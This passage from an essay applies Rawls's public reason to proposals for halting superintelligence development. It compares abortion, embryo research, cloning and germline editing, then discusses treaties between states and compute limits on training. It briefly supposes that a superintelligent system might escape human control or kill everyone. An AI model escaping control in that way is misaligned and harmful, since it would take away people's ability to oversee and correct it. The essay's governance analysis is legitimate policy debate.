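### Five cases side by side

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues that governments should be able to halt AI development worldwide, acknowledges that no historical analogy is perfect. Each biological case resembles superintelligence in some respects and differs in others.

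| | Abortion | Embryo research | Human cloning | Germline editing | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of demand | High | Moderate, mostly from scientists | Very low | Low for disease, uncertain for enhancement | Very high, from companies and governments |
| Agreed facts | Most | Most | Most, including the danger | Most, including the present danger | Few, since experts dispute the risk |
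| A checkable line | Weeks of pregnancy | Fourteen days | Transfer to a womb | Transfer to a womb | Amount of computing, an imperfect proxy |
| Can objectors abstain? | Yes, but not on behalf of the fetus | Yes, but not on behalf of the embryo | Yes | Mostly, though edits may spread to their descendants | No |
| Reversibility | The law, but not each abortion | The law, but not the loss of embryos | The law, but not the birth of a clone | The law, but perhaps not the inherited change | A ban, but perhaps not a decision to build |
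| Number of actors | Millions of women and their doctors | Licensed laboratories | A few laboratories | A few laboratories and startups | A few leading companies now, more as costs fall |

Superintelligence would be easier to regulate than abortion in one respect, because a government could watch the few companies able to build it much more easily than millions of private decisions. But demand for it is stronger than demand for cloning was, and there is less agreement on the facts. Whether people can abstain and whether the outcome can be reversed matter most for public reason, because they affect what a majority can fairly ask of the people it outvotes.

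A law that nobody can opt out of is not unusual. A pacifist lives under the protection of her country's army, and someone who fears nuclear weapons may live near a base that stores them. The World's interviewee called superintelligence "an incredibly radical thing to just force on us all undemocratically." A vote would answer the charge that this is undemocratic, since the losers would have had a say. But it would not give them the freedom Rawls could offer Catholics on abortion, which was to decline to exercise the right themselves.

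Rawls also told the losers to keep arguing, and the hope of winning later makes defeat bearable when people cannot abstain. Irish opponents of abortion can still ask for another vote. If a country votes to build superintelligence and the system kills everyone, there will be no later vote. Even if everyone survived, later votes might not change anything that mattered, because the system might have escaped human control or the company that owned it might have become more powerful than the legislature.

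This gives supporters of building superintelligence an odd advantage. Suppose a country votes on the question every four years for twenty years, and supporters have a 20% chance of winning each time. If the country could undo either result at the next vote, it would probably spend most of those twenty years under a ban. But if it cannot undo a decision to build, supporters need to win only one of the five votes, and their chance of doing so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

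Rawls's theory suggests that a bare majority may not be entitled to decide to build superintelligence. In *Political Liberalism* he argued that repealing the basic liberties in the First Amendment would be a breakdown of the US Constitution rather than a valid amendment, even if the repeal followed the correct procedure. A majority acts under a constitution, he reasoned, and may not use its power to destroy it. A vote to build superintelligence might carry a substantial risk of ending the constitution, though that would not be its aim. It doesn't follow that the losers could resist by force, but the usual argument for accepting defeat is weaker, and a government would need more than a narrow win to answer them.

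Supporters of building superintelligence can reply that the deaths of patients during a ban are irreversible too. These deaths are a strong reason to keep a ban short, but the patients' fellow citizens can still take up their cause and win the next vote.

It also matters whether the decision people are voting on can be reversed. Parliament could fund safety research this year and stop next year, and it could order a company to delete an unreleased model. Aguirre thinks each step in developing a system makes the next harder to refuse, because a company that has spent heavily on the system will press to use it, and someone may steal or leak it. No government can recall copies once they are in circulation.

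### A decision among states

The argument so far assumes one country with one electorate. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to the draft agreement. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The arithmetic of repeated votes also applies across countries. If ten countries could each build superintelligence, and each had an independent 10% chance of deciding to, the chance of at least one deciding to would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

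Rawls designed public reason for the citizens of one democracy, but in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he extended it to foreign policy, where the participants are peoples rather than individuals. They include liberal democracies and what he called decent peoples, who may have no elections but respect basic human rights, consult their members and do not attack their neighbors. Their leaders owe one another reasons based on principles that all such peoples could accept, such as independence, equality, keeping treaties and self-defense. Survival is clearly an admissible reason on this account, so a prime minister who opposes superintelligence because it might kill everyone could say so to any government in the world.

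The theory is less helpful when governments disagree. Citizens who reach a stand-off can vote, and the result is binding law. Peoples have no common legislature, and Rawls did not want them to have one. Following Kant, he thought a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars. A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, which is why the UN's vote of 84 to 34 on cloning changed no country's law. If governments reach a stand-off over superintelligence, those that want to build it can go ahead.

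It is also unclear which states belong among Rawls's peoples. He excluded "outlaw states," which break the rules when it suits them, and he thought democracies should keep some nuclear weapons while such states exist. He did not classify China. An American president who considered China an outlaw state could use the same reasoning to justify building superintelligence first.

Reciprocity matters between peoples too, and arms control has often failed for lack of it. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs under the Baruch Plan, but only after every other country had accepted international control. The Soviet Union refused. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues drew the lesson for AI that rivals cannot be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. The draft agreement avoids this mistake with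 China, because the United States would give up its lead and the two countries would govern the treaty together. But India or Brazil might ask why those two should make the decisions for everyone. The draft's justification is that the treaty can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve each change. This practical reason fits badly with Rawls's principle that peoples are equal.

Governments may also agree without sharing reasons. In the debate Shapira hosted, Tegmark predicted that China would not let its companies race to build superintelligence, because the Communist Party would never tolerate a technology that might overthrow it. He also gave a secondhand account from Elon Musk, who said he had warned senior Chinese officials of this in 2023 and seen "a lot of long faces." The Party's wish to stay in power is not a reason that free and equal citizens could accept, but another government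 can understand it and rely on it. An agreement on this basis resembles convergence more than Rawls's kind of public reason. It could easily be only a modus vivendi, since the Party's reason to hold back would disappear if Chinese engineers came to believe that they could control a superintelligence.

The draft agreement therefore assumes that the parties will not trust one another and relies on inspection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a smaller first step, in which governments build an "off switch" (the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work) before they agree on whether to use it. A government that thinks the risk is small could accept this as insurance.

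### Counting operations instead of days

Inspectors need something to check, and the most popular candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A limit on compute would share some advantages of the fourteen-day rule on embryo research. Governments can negotiate over a number, inspectors can check compliance from records without defining intelligence, and people can support the limit for different reasons.

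The two main proposals are much further apart than the proposals for embryos were. Aguirre proposes a starting limit of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft agreement's starting limit of 10²⁴. The draft would also require approval for any training run above 10²² operations.

In March 2025 Aguirre's limit was higher than anyone had reached, so, like the fourteen-day rule in 1990, it would have restricted nothing at first. The draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would have forbidden companies to train another DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that much compute. The draft acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and starts low for that reason. The fourteen-day rule was tied to a visible change in the embryo, the appearance of the primitive streak, but no comparable change happens in a computer at 10²⁴ operations.

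Inspectors could not simply trust a company's records, because breaking a compute limit might endanger everyone, whereas a laboratory that broke the fourteen-day rule would destroy an embryo a few days late. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored building. By Aguirre's rough figures, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an unmonitored group of sixteen would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴. In about a week, though, it would reach the level that requires approval, and inspectors would have little chance of noticing.

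The limit on chips is also not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. The draft would therefore restrict research on better algorithms. By contrast, the fourteen-day rule restricts what scientists may do to an embryo but not what they may think or publish about it. Barnett objects that stopping progress in algorithms would mean policing "what is ordinarily considered free speech." Rawls counted freedom of speech among the basic liberties, so supporters would need a very strong public reason for such a restriction. Preventing extinction might be strong enough, but only for citizens who accept that the danger is real.

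Better algorithms also make a fixed compute limit less strict. An embryo on day fourteen is at the same stage now as in 1990, but a given amount of computing produces a more capable model every year. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for the same result fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If training for general AI systems improved at that rate, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ within five years to keep out the same systems. Barnett once estimated that 10²⁴ operations would eventually be enough to train human-level AI. If he was right, the draft's much stricter limit would also eventually fail unless governments lowered it.

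The British Parliament has been able to leave the fourteen-day limit unchanged for 36 years, and current proposals would extend it. A compute limit would weaken every year if governments left it unchanged. To keep it equally strict, they would have to lower it repeatedly, and each time some companies would lose the right to train models that had been legal the year before.
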